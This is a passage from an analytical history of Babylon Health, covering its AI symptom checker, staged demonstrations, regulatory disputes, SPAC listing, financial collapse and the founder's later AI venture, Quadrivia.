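Another of Sifted's sources said that separate teams had built the company's tools without much thought for how they would fit together. For example, if a patient told the symptom checker that they smoked, the information wouldn't reach the tool that showed how lifestyle affects the risk of disease. *Deceptive Stories About Scale* (Powell, 2026), a case study of Babylon in the NHS, reports that employees who spoke to Wired described symptom checkers built around decision trees that were "not very complex".

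### Taking the chatbot abroad

Parsa wanted the software to serve everyone on earth, but a model built on British patients doesn't work as well in other countries. A former employee told Sifted that Babylon underestimated this problem when it signed a deal in 2018 to offer its app in several Asian countries. A headache and fever might mean a cold in Britain and dengue fever in South East Asia, so Babylon had to hire scores of local doctors to enter new data. It also hadn't expected the cost of translation into several languages per country.

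Johri presented the same problem as a strength of the design. He told Undark in 2019 that staff could adjust the model to local disease, since a patient with vomiting, fever and diarrhoea is less likely to have malaria in London than in Rwanda. Babylon operated in Rwanda as Babyl. Rwanda's Ministry of Health and Babyl promised in an undated press release that the chatbot would bring "the power of a doctor's brain" to people's phones.

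In December 2021, Babylon launched an AI triage tool in Rwanda for the nurses in its call centre, according to Digital Health News' *Babylon launches AI-powered triage tool in Rwanda* (2021). The tool prompted the nurses with questions, gathered the patient's symptoms and helped them choose where to send the patient. If the patient needed an appointment, the doctor received the same information. This is a more modest use of AI than the press release promised, and arguably safer, because a trained person could notice a strange suggestion before it reached the patient.

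### The demonstration on stage

Parsa's June 2018 demonstration at the Royal College of Physicians ended with a video consultation and facial analysis. During the demonstration, he told the audience, "None of this is a show, all of this will be in the market." Two former senior employees told Sifted that the video he presented was a mock-up by a marketing firm. One of them said that Babylon had developed several of the elements in it, but that the video portal as a whole did not yet exist.

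If the employees are right, the first half of Parsa's sentence, "None of this is a show", was misleading. Their accounts contradict the second half less clearly, because "will be in the market" is a promise about the future, and an audience could have understood from it that the product was unfinished. The accounts don't establish whether Parsa knew how the marketing firm had made the video, although he vouched for it. Sifted tried several times to reach him by email and phone and got no response.

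Babylon later took the video of the event off its website and social channels. One of the former employees said it did so after criticism for calling the chatbot a diagnostic tool. Watkins believes that the medical devices regulator, the MHRA, ordered the removal, while Harvey suspects pressure from the Royal College of Physicians and other medical bodies, but neither claims direct knowledge. The company said at the time that it was "constantly refreshing the website" and often removed older material.

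Harvey told MedCity News about an earlier demonstration for a BBC film crew. The real system froze a lot and wasn't always accurate, he said, so data scientists slept in the office for several nights to build a "flashy-looking thing" solely for the filming. He said it was "nothing like the actual real product". According to Powell, a designer told Wired a similar story involving one specialist and one night. Harvey does not name the programme, so it is unclear whether it was the Horizon episode that Parsa had cited to TechRadar. Rory Cellan-Jones, the BBC's former technology correspondent, has since admitted in *Bye Bye Babylon* (2023) that he overhyped the company.

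Parsa had used the Horizon episode as evidence of how well the existing product worked, which a demonstration cannot show. Start-ups often build rough versions for demonstrations, and these can honestly illustrate what a company hopes to make.

### The regulators

Three British regulators dealt with Babylon, but only the MHRA was responsible for the chatbot as a medical device. The CQC inspected the company's human doctors. Its report *Babylon Healthcare Services Ltd* records that the July 2016 inspection did not cover the newly launched symptom checker. Inspectors found the video consultations safe and effective. Parsa, the chief executive, was then also the registered manager, who has legal responsibility for meeting the care regulations.

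The next inspection, in July 2017, found that the service was not safe or effective in some areas. Doctors had not always taken a thorough history before prescribing, information did not always reach the patient's own GP, and Babylon had no system to ensure that anyone monitored patients' conditions, according to pharmaphorum's *Online doctor service Babylon tried to gag critical report*. Babylon asked the High Court to block the report, but a judge refused on 8 December and the CQC published it the same day. Babylon then dropped the challenge and agreed to pay the regulator's costs of £11,000, according to Digital Health News' *Babylon Healthcare drops legal challenge against CQC* (2017).

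Butt argued that the report contained "key errors" and that Babylon had a "duty" to point out the regulator's shortcomings in digital care. Emails that came out the following year showed that the company had also questioned the inspectors' qualifications and alleged that the chief inspector, Steve Field, might be biased. It said that two organisations where he had roles were planning digital services that might compete with its own, according to Digital Health News' *Babylon threatened to sue CQC, emails reveal* (2018). The CQC stood by its findings. Babylon had fixed the problems by February 2019, and after an inspection that September the CQC rated it "Good" overall and "Outstanding" for leadership. The dispute is relevant to how Babylon handled criticism, but the CQC did not assess the company's AI in either the bad report or the good ones.

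In October 2018, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) upheld three complaints about Babylon's slogan "See an NHS GP in minutes for free 24/7". This ruling wasn't about AI either. The adverts didn't explain that patients would have to leave their existing GP, that only people living or working near one of five London surgeries could join, or that registration could take a week or more. Babylon answered that its website mentioned the change of GP several times during sign-up and that "in minutes" described the service after registration. The ASA ruled in *Babylon Healthcare Services Ltd* that people needed to know these things before they started signing up.

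The MHRA had limited powers over the chatbot because Babylon had registered it as a Class 1 medical device, the lowest-risk category, which also includes walking sticks. Manufacturers in this class generally declare their own compliance, so Babylon could release the chatbot without any outside body first testing its medical advice. The company labelled the chatbot's answers "information only". In guidance updated in 2020, the MHRA warned that giving lay users even an "indicative diagnosis" might count as direct diagnosis, Powell notes. By that standard, Parsa's talk of diagnosis suggested that the chatbot needed stricter regulation, but the guidance came after his best-known claims.

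Watkins had been sending the MHRA his concerns since 2017, and he met its officials in October 2020. Duncan McPherson, its clinical director for devices, then wrote to him: "Your concerns are all valid and ones that we share." This letter is the strongest official support for Watkins's criticism, but it is not the result of a published investigation. According to *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app* (Lintern, 2021), McPherson added that several of the issues fell outside the agency's remit, that confidentiality prevented him from discussing any particular case, and that planned powers to regulate such software more strictly would no longer come into force.

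Babylon replied that the MHRA had made no public statement about the safety of its product and had imposed no penalty. It said the chatbot had passed several independent assessments in the previous three years, and that the company was seeking certification under the newer European rules even though Brexit meant it no longer had to.

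## The promise of affordable care, the investors and the collapse

Parsa's case for cheap care started from wages. If about two thirds of healthcare spending goes on salaries, software that takes over part of the staff's work should lower the bill. The full saving depends on patients not using more care. If software took over 30% of the work, spending would fall by 20% (30% of two thirds), before the cost of the software. But if the easier service led patients to use 25% more care, the whole saving would disappear.

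This condition mattered a great deal to Babylon because it was paid by capitation, a fixed fee for each patient. A practice that charges per consultation earns more when patients come more often, but under capitation every extra appointment reduces profit. Babylon could make money only if its patients' care cost less than the fees it received.

In Britain, the NHS fee covered only GP care, so the NHS kept the savings when the app prevented a hospital visit. Babylon's *GP at hand London launch* puts an emergency department visit at £138 and a GP appointment at £31, a saving of £107 for each patient the app steered to a GP instead. In the US, Babylon signed "value-based care" contracts. An insurer paid it a much larger fixed sum per member, and Babylon became responsible for the member's hospital bills too. It could keep the savings, but it also had to pay when patients were sicker or costlier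 than expected.

### What Parsa and Babylon told investors

Babylon raised $550 million in August 2019, from investors including Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and the Swedish firm Kinnevik, and turned to the US. Sifted reported that Parsa then gave senior staff copies of *Blitzscaling*, a book about growing companies very fast. A former senior leader remembered him saying that Babylon couldn't concentrate on a single condition, "because if we do we won't fulfil promises to investors". That is one person's recollection, but Babylon did keep adding products and countries.

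In June 2021 Babylon agreed to merge with Alkuri Global, a SPAC (a listed shell company that takes a private firm public by merging with it). The deal valued the combined company at $4.2 billion, and Babylon (2021) expected it to raise $575 million. The investor presentation filed by Alkuri Global (2021) opens with Parsa's old promise of affordable care for "every person on Earth". About 14 million of the 24 million people Babylon then covered lived in Rwanda and South East Asia, but it expected only 4% of its 2021 revenue to come from emerging markets and 84% from the US.

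Babylon's managers forecast that the company would roughly break even in 2023:

| | 2020 (actual) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $79m | $321m | $710m | $1,484m |
| Gross margin (revenue left after the direct cost of care) | 15% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Adjusted profit or loss, before interest, tax and depreciation | –$142m | –$140m | –$119m | $5m |

The forecast depended on Babylon's gross margin on each value-based contract, which the company expected to rise from about 5% at the start to more than 30% by the third year. The cost of care would have to fall from about 95% of the fee to about 70%, a drop of about a quarter. Babylon planned to cut costs by treating illness earlier, automating administrative work and using digital triage to send more patients to cheaper staff.

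Babylon's evidence for such savings was thin. It put hospital costs for GP at Hand patients 15% to 35% below the local average, after adjusting for age, sex and some other factors. But people who choose an app-based practice may be healthier than others of the same age. In the US, Babylon estimated savings of $430 per member per year from avoided emergency visits. That estimate relied on a survey in which 34% of members said they would otherwise have gone to an emergency room or urgent care, and it assumed that 80% of those who named the emergency room then stayed away.

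In the same presentation, Babylon was more careful about the AI than Parsa had been in 2018. It claimed results "comparable to doctors" only "under selective test conditions" and added that its digital tools "do not offer a diagnosis".

Babylon also warned investors that the plan might fail. In its *Form F-4* (2021), the prospectus for the merger, the company disclosed net losses of $188.0 million in 2019 and $140.3 million in 2020. It expected costs to "increase substantially" and cautioned that it might never make a profit. The presentation listed the risk that caring for patients would cost more than the health plans paid. Companies going public routinely print such warnings, but this one concerned the assumption that the forecast depended on.

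According to the prospectus, shares held by Parsa, his family foundation and his investment vehicle would carry 15 votes each, compared with one for an ordinary share. These three holders would also receive 38.8 million more shares, which would keep their value only if the share price hit certain targets.

### Why Babylon lost money on British patients

On 26 May 2022, someone at a Babylon "Ask the CEO" event asked Parsa whether he would expand the company's GP services in Britain. He answered that Babylon was "overwhelmed with demand" but had to be careful because it lost money on every patient who joined. According to Pulse's *Babylon ‘cautious’ to expand UK GP services amid cash losses*, he explained that the government paid for only two or three uses a year by patients of the age Babylon typically had, but they used Babylon six to seven times.

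A rough calculation can use the midpoints of Parsa's numbers, 2.5 uses covered by the fee and 6.5 actual uses. If each use cost Babylon what the fee allowed for it, AI would have had to remove four of the 6.5 uses that Babylon had to pay for, or about 60%, for the company to break even. The share is 50% with the most favourable of his numbers (three and six) and 71% with the least favourable (two and seven).

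These percentages do not come from Babylon's accounts, and another of Parsa's remarks suggests that the assumption of equal cost overstates Babylon's costs. Digital Health's *Babylon Health careful of UK expansion as it loses money* quotes him as saying, "We used to lose a lot of money, we lose a little money now." At equal cost, Babylon would have spent £2.60 for every £1 it received, a large loss. If the loss was small, either Babylon had already cut its cost per use to roughly 40% of what the fee allowed for, or many of the uses were brief and cheap.

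That is the best evidence from the British business for Parsa's argument, although it doesn't show that AI was responsible. Nurses also saved Babylon money. In 2020 its triage nurses dealt with 32% of their calls without passing the patient to a senior nurse or a GP.

A former employee told Sifted that the NHS paid about £100 per patient per year. At £31 per appointment, the figure in Babylon's launch document, £100 covers just over three appointments, close to the number Parsa gave.

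Pulse noted in 2021 that critics had accused GP at Hand of "cherry-picking" younger, healthier patients. But the NHS pays less for such patients, and Babylon's patients used the service far more than the NHS had assumed in setting the fee, which reduced the profit they should have brought under capitation. Some of that use probably met needs that people had previously ignored because getting an appointment was too much trouble. Easier access is good for patients, but it doesn't make care cheaper to provide.

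Babylon continued to point to savings elsewhere in the health service. At an investor conference in January 2023, it reported that members were 60% less likely to call the NHS non-emergency helpline a year after joining, according to PYMNTS's *Babylon Health Delivers 1M+ Telehealth Appointments, Easing Pressure on NHS*. If the app caused that fall, Babylon paid for a reduction in calls that benefited the NHS.

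### From the listing to the liquidation

Babylon's shares began trading in New York on 22 October 2021. DOTmed's *Babylon completes $4.2 billion merger with Alkuri Global* (2021) reprinted the merger announcement, in which Parsa said the company was "only just getting started".

Babylon's listing had already raised less than planned. Two weeks before it, the company had expected access to as much as $775 million, according to SPACInsider's *Alkuri Global Acquisition Corp*. Outside investors had committed $230 million of this, and the lender AlbaCore had offered up to $200 million. The remaining $345 million depended on Alkuri's shareholders, who could take their cash back instead of accepting Babylon shares. Investors pulled out on the eve of the listing, leaving Babylon $300 million short, Sifted reported.

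When Babylon announced its 2021 results, it quoted Parsa as promising to concentrate on better margins and to prepare for "high margin software licensing growth in 2023". By late May 2022 the share price had dropped from around $10 to $1, according to the health policy journal HSJ. In August Babylon cut its NHS service in Birmingham and confirmed that it had ended a ten-year contract with the Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust early. The company called this a "mutual decision", the New Statesman reported. It also laid off hundreds of staff.

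In October 2022, Parsa told Sifted that taking the company public was his "biggest mistake", and that some of his investors had pushed for it too (*‘My biggest mistake was taking the company public’*, 2022). A month later he told the Financial Times that the listing had been an "unbelievable, unmitigated disaster". The company still expected to become profitable when he spoke to Hagen, in *Q&A*, in February 2023.

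In May 2023 Babylon announced a plan to leave the stock market, with a further loan of up to $34.5 million from AlbaCore (MobiHealthNews' *Digital health firm Babylon plans to go private*). On 28 June it said AlbaCore would transfer Babylon's main businesses to MindMaze, a Swiss neurotechnology company, and that shareholders would get nothing. The deal fell through on 7 August, and Babylon began leaving its core US business. Four days later, Forbes reported that Babylon was winding down its service in Rwanda, which could disrupt care for 2.8 million people. On 15 August Babylon announced the liquidation of its US operations.

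The British business went into administration in September, and eMed, a US company, bought it for about £500,000. GP at Hand continued under eMed's name. The Times had estimated Parsa's fortune at £825 million in 2021 and reported in October 2023 that it was gone, according to *Babylon Health*, a history of the company by the campaign group NHS For Sale.

No court or regulator is known to have found that Parsa misled investors. Missing a forecast does not prove deceit, and Babylon disclosed its losses and the main risks before the merger.

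### The listing, the contracts or the technology

The failed listing explains when Babylon ran short of cash, but not why it needed so much. Babylon had lost $328 million in the two years before the merger. Its managers had forecast adjusted losses of $259 million for 2021 and 2022 together, followed by a small profit. Even after the $300 million shortfall, the merger and AlbaCore's loan gave Babylon access to as much as $475 million. That would have covered the forecast losses, though the forecast left out interest and the cost of buying other companies.

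By early 2022, Babylon's losses were running well ahead of that plan. It reported a first-quarter loss of $29.1 million, but without a $78.8 million gain related to going public, the loss would have been about $108 million. The forecast adjusted loss for the whole year was $119 million. The two losses are calculated slightly differently, but the gap is too wide for that to be the main reason.

Sifted wrote that Babylon's loss doubled to $63.2 million in the first quarter of 2023, but if the same correction is made and the earlier gain is left out, the loss fell by about 40%. Babylon was losing money more slowly when its funding ran out, though it was still losing about 20 cents for every dollar of revenue.

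Revenue easily beat the forecast, reaching $1.1 billion in 2022. The value-based contracts' share of revenue rose from 32.9% in 2020 to 92.5% in 2022, according to Babylon's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. Software licensing fell from 31.0% to 2.6%. Babylon had grown by taking responsibility for other people's medical bills, so its growth is weak evidence of demand for its AI.

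An article published by INFORMS (2023), an association for operations research, blames these contracts. Babylon had taken them on in 12 states, some for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, because it believed its AI would keep costs down. In Missouri, many Medicaid patients had no smartphone or one too basic to run the app, a former employee told Sifted, so Babylon built a web version and sent staff door to door to sign people up. This cost an extra $3 million to $5 million.

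But Medicaid can't be the whole explanation. By early 2023, 60% of the revenue from value-based contracts came from Ambetter, a commercial insurance product. And $5 million is small compared with losses of this size.

The contracts and the technology are hard to separate as explanations, because whether a fixed fee is too low depends on what care costs. The contracts would have made money if the software had reduced patients' need for paid care as much as Babylon forecast. Former staff told Sifted that the technology never came close to making a real difference to healthcare. The technology is the most basic of the three explanations, since a successful listing would have given Babylon more time without lowering its costs.

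Parsa had offered investors a business that would use AI to make care cheaper by 2023, and it failed to do so. Its collapse doesn't rule out AI making care cheaper. One former employee blamed products "stretching across 20 or 30 verticals", from South East Asia to North America, and a company that had worked on one of them for longer might have done better.

### Quadrivia

Parsa announced his next company, Quadrivia, on LinkedIn on 12 November 2024. The Swedish investor Norrsken backed it with an undisclosed sum (Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health’s Parsa founds new AI medical assistant venture, Quadrivia*). Quadrivia's product, first called Qu and now Q, is an AI assistant for clinicians. It uses large language models to talk to patients, follow up with them after operations and help with administration.

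Parsa was much more cautious about Quadrivia's assistant than he had been at Babylon's events, where he had argued that diagnosis doesn't need a doctor. The assistant was "just at the beginning of its journey", he said in Sifted's *Babylon founder Ali Parsa launches AI assistant for doctors* (2024), and the company said it needed further improvement before anyone deployed it. Quadrivia presents the assistant as a tool "for clinicians, by clinicians", according to pharmaphorum's *Ali Parsa is back in digital health with start-up Quadrivia*.

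Parsa's claim about how much work AI can do is also narrower. In a podcast interview online by March 2026, he described software that could handle 20% to 30% of repetitive clinical tasks, such as calls before and after surgery, according to the summary in SCALE Community's *Can AI Fix Clinical Workflows?*. The software would work within limits set by clinicians and support rather than replace them.

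A 30% reduction would not have saved GP at Hand. Even applied to all of a patient's 6.5 uses a year, it would have left about 4.5, well above the two or three that the NHS paid for. Quadrivia, however, intends to sell its assistant to healthcare providers, insurers and drug companies, so its customers will carry the risk that the software doesn't save them money.

Parsa still expects AI to make essential care affordable for every person on earth. In a launch statement carried by ParlayMe, he now puts more weight on the imbalance between "elastic demand and constrained supply". People want more care when it is easier to get, as Babylon's British patients did, while the number of clinicians grows slowly. Parsa argues that AI can make the supply elastic too, which would require each additional conversation to cost very little and take hardly any of a clinician's time.

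Parsa now talks about the speed of Babylon's growth, as well as the SPAC, when he discusses its failure. SCALE Community summarises his view as a preference for slow, scientific work over Silicon Valley "hyper-growth". This is a clear change from when he gave his managers the book *Blitzscaling*, and it is closer to what his former employees said went wrong.

Some of Babylon's old language has returned, though in a supplier's marketing. Google Cloud's *Meet the healthcare platform delivering human-quality care with Gemini*, an undated case study online in August 2026, describes Q as performing "on a par with human clinicians" in a large trial on real-life cases. The claim covers only "designated routine tasks", so it is more modest than Babylon's in 2018. The case study reports that Q's "Care Delivery Success" rose from 73.0% to 82.3% and that it scored 98.4% for "No-Harm Clinical Safety".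 But it doesn't define either measure or give the clinicians' scores, so readers can't check the comparison. It also gives no figures for what care costs with and without Q.
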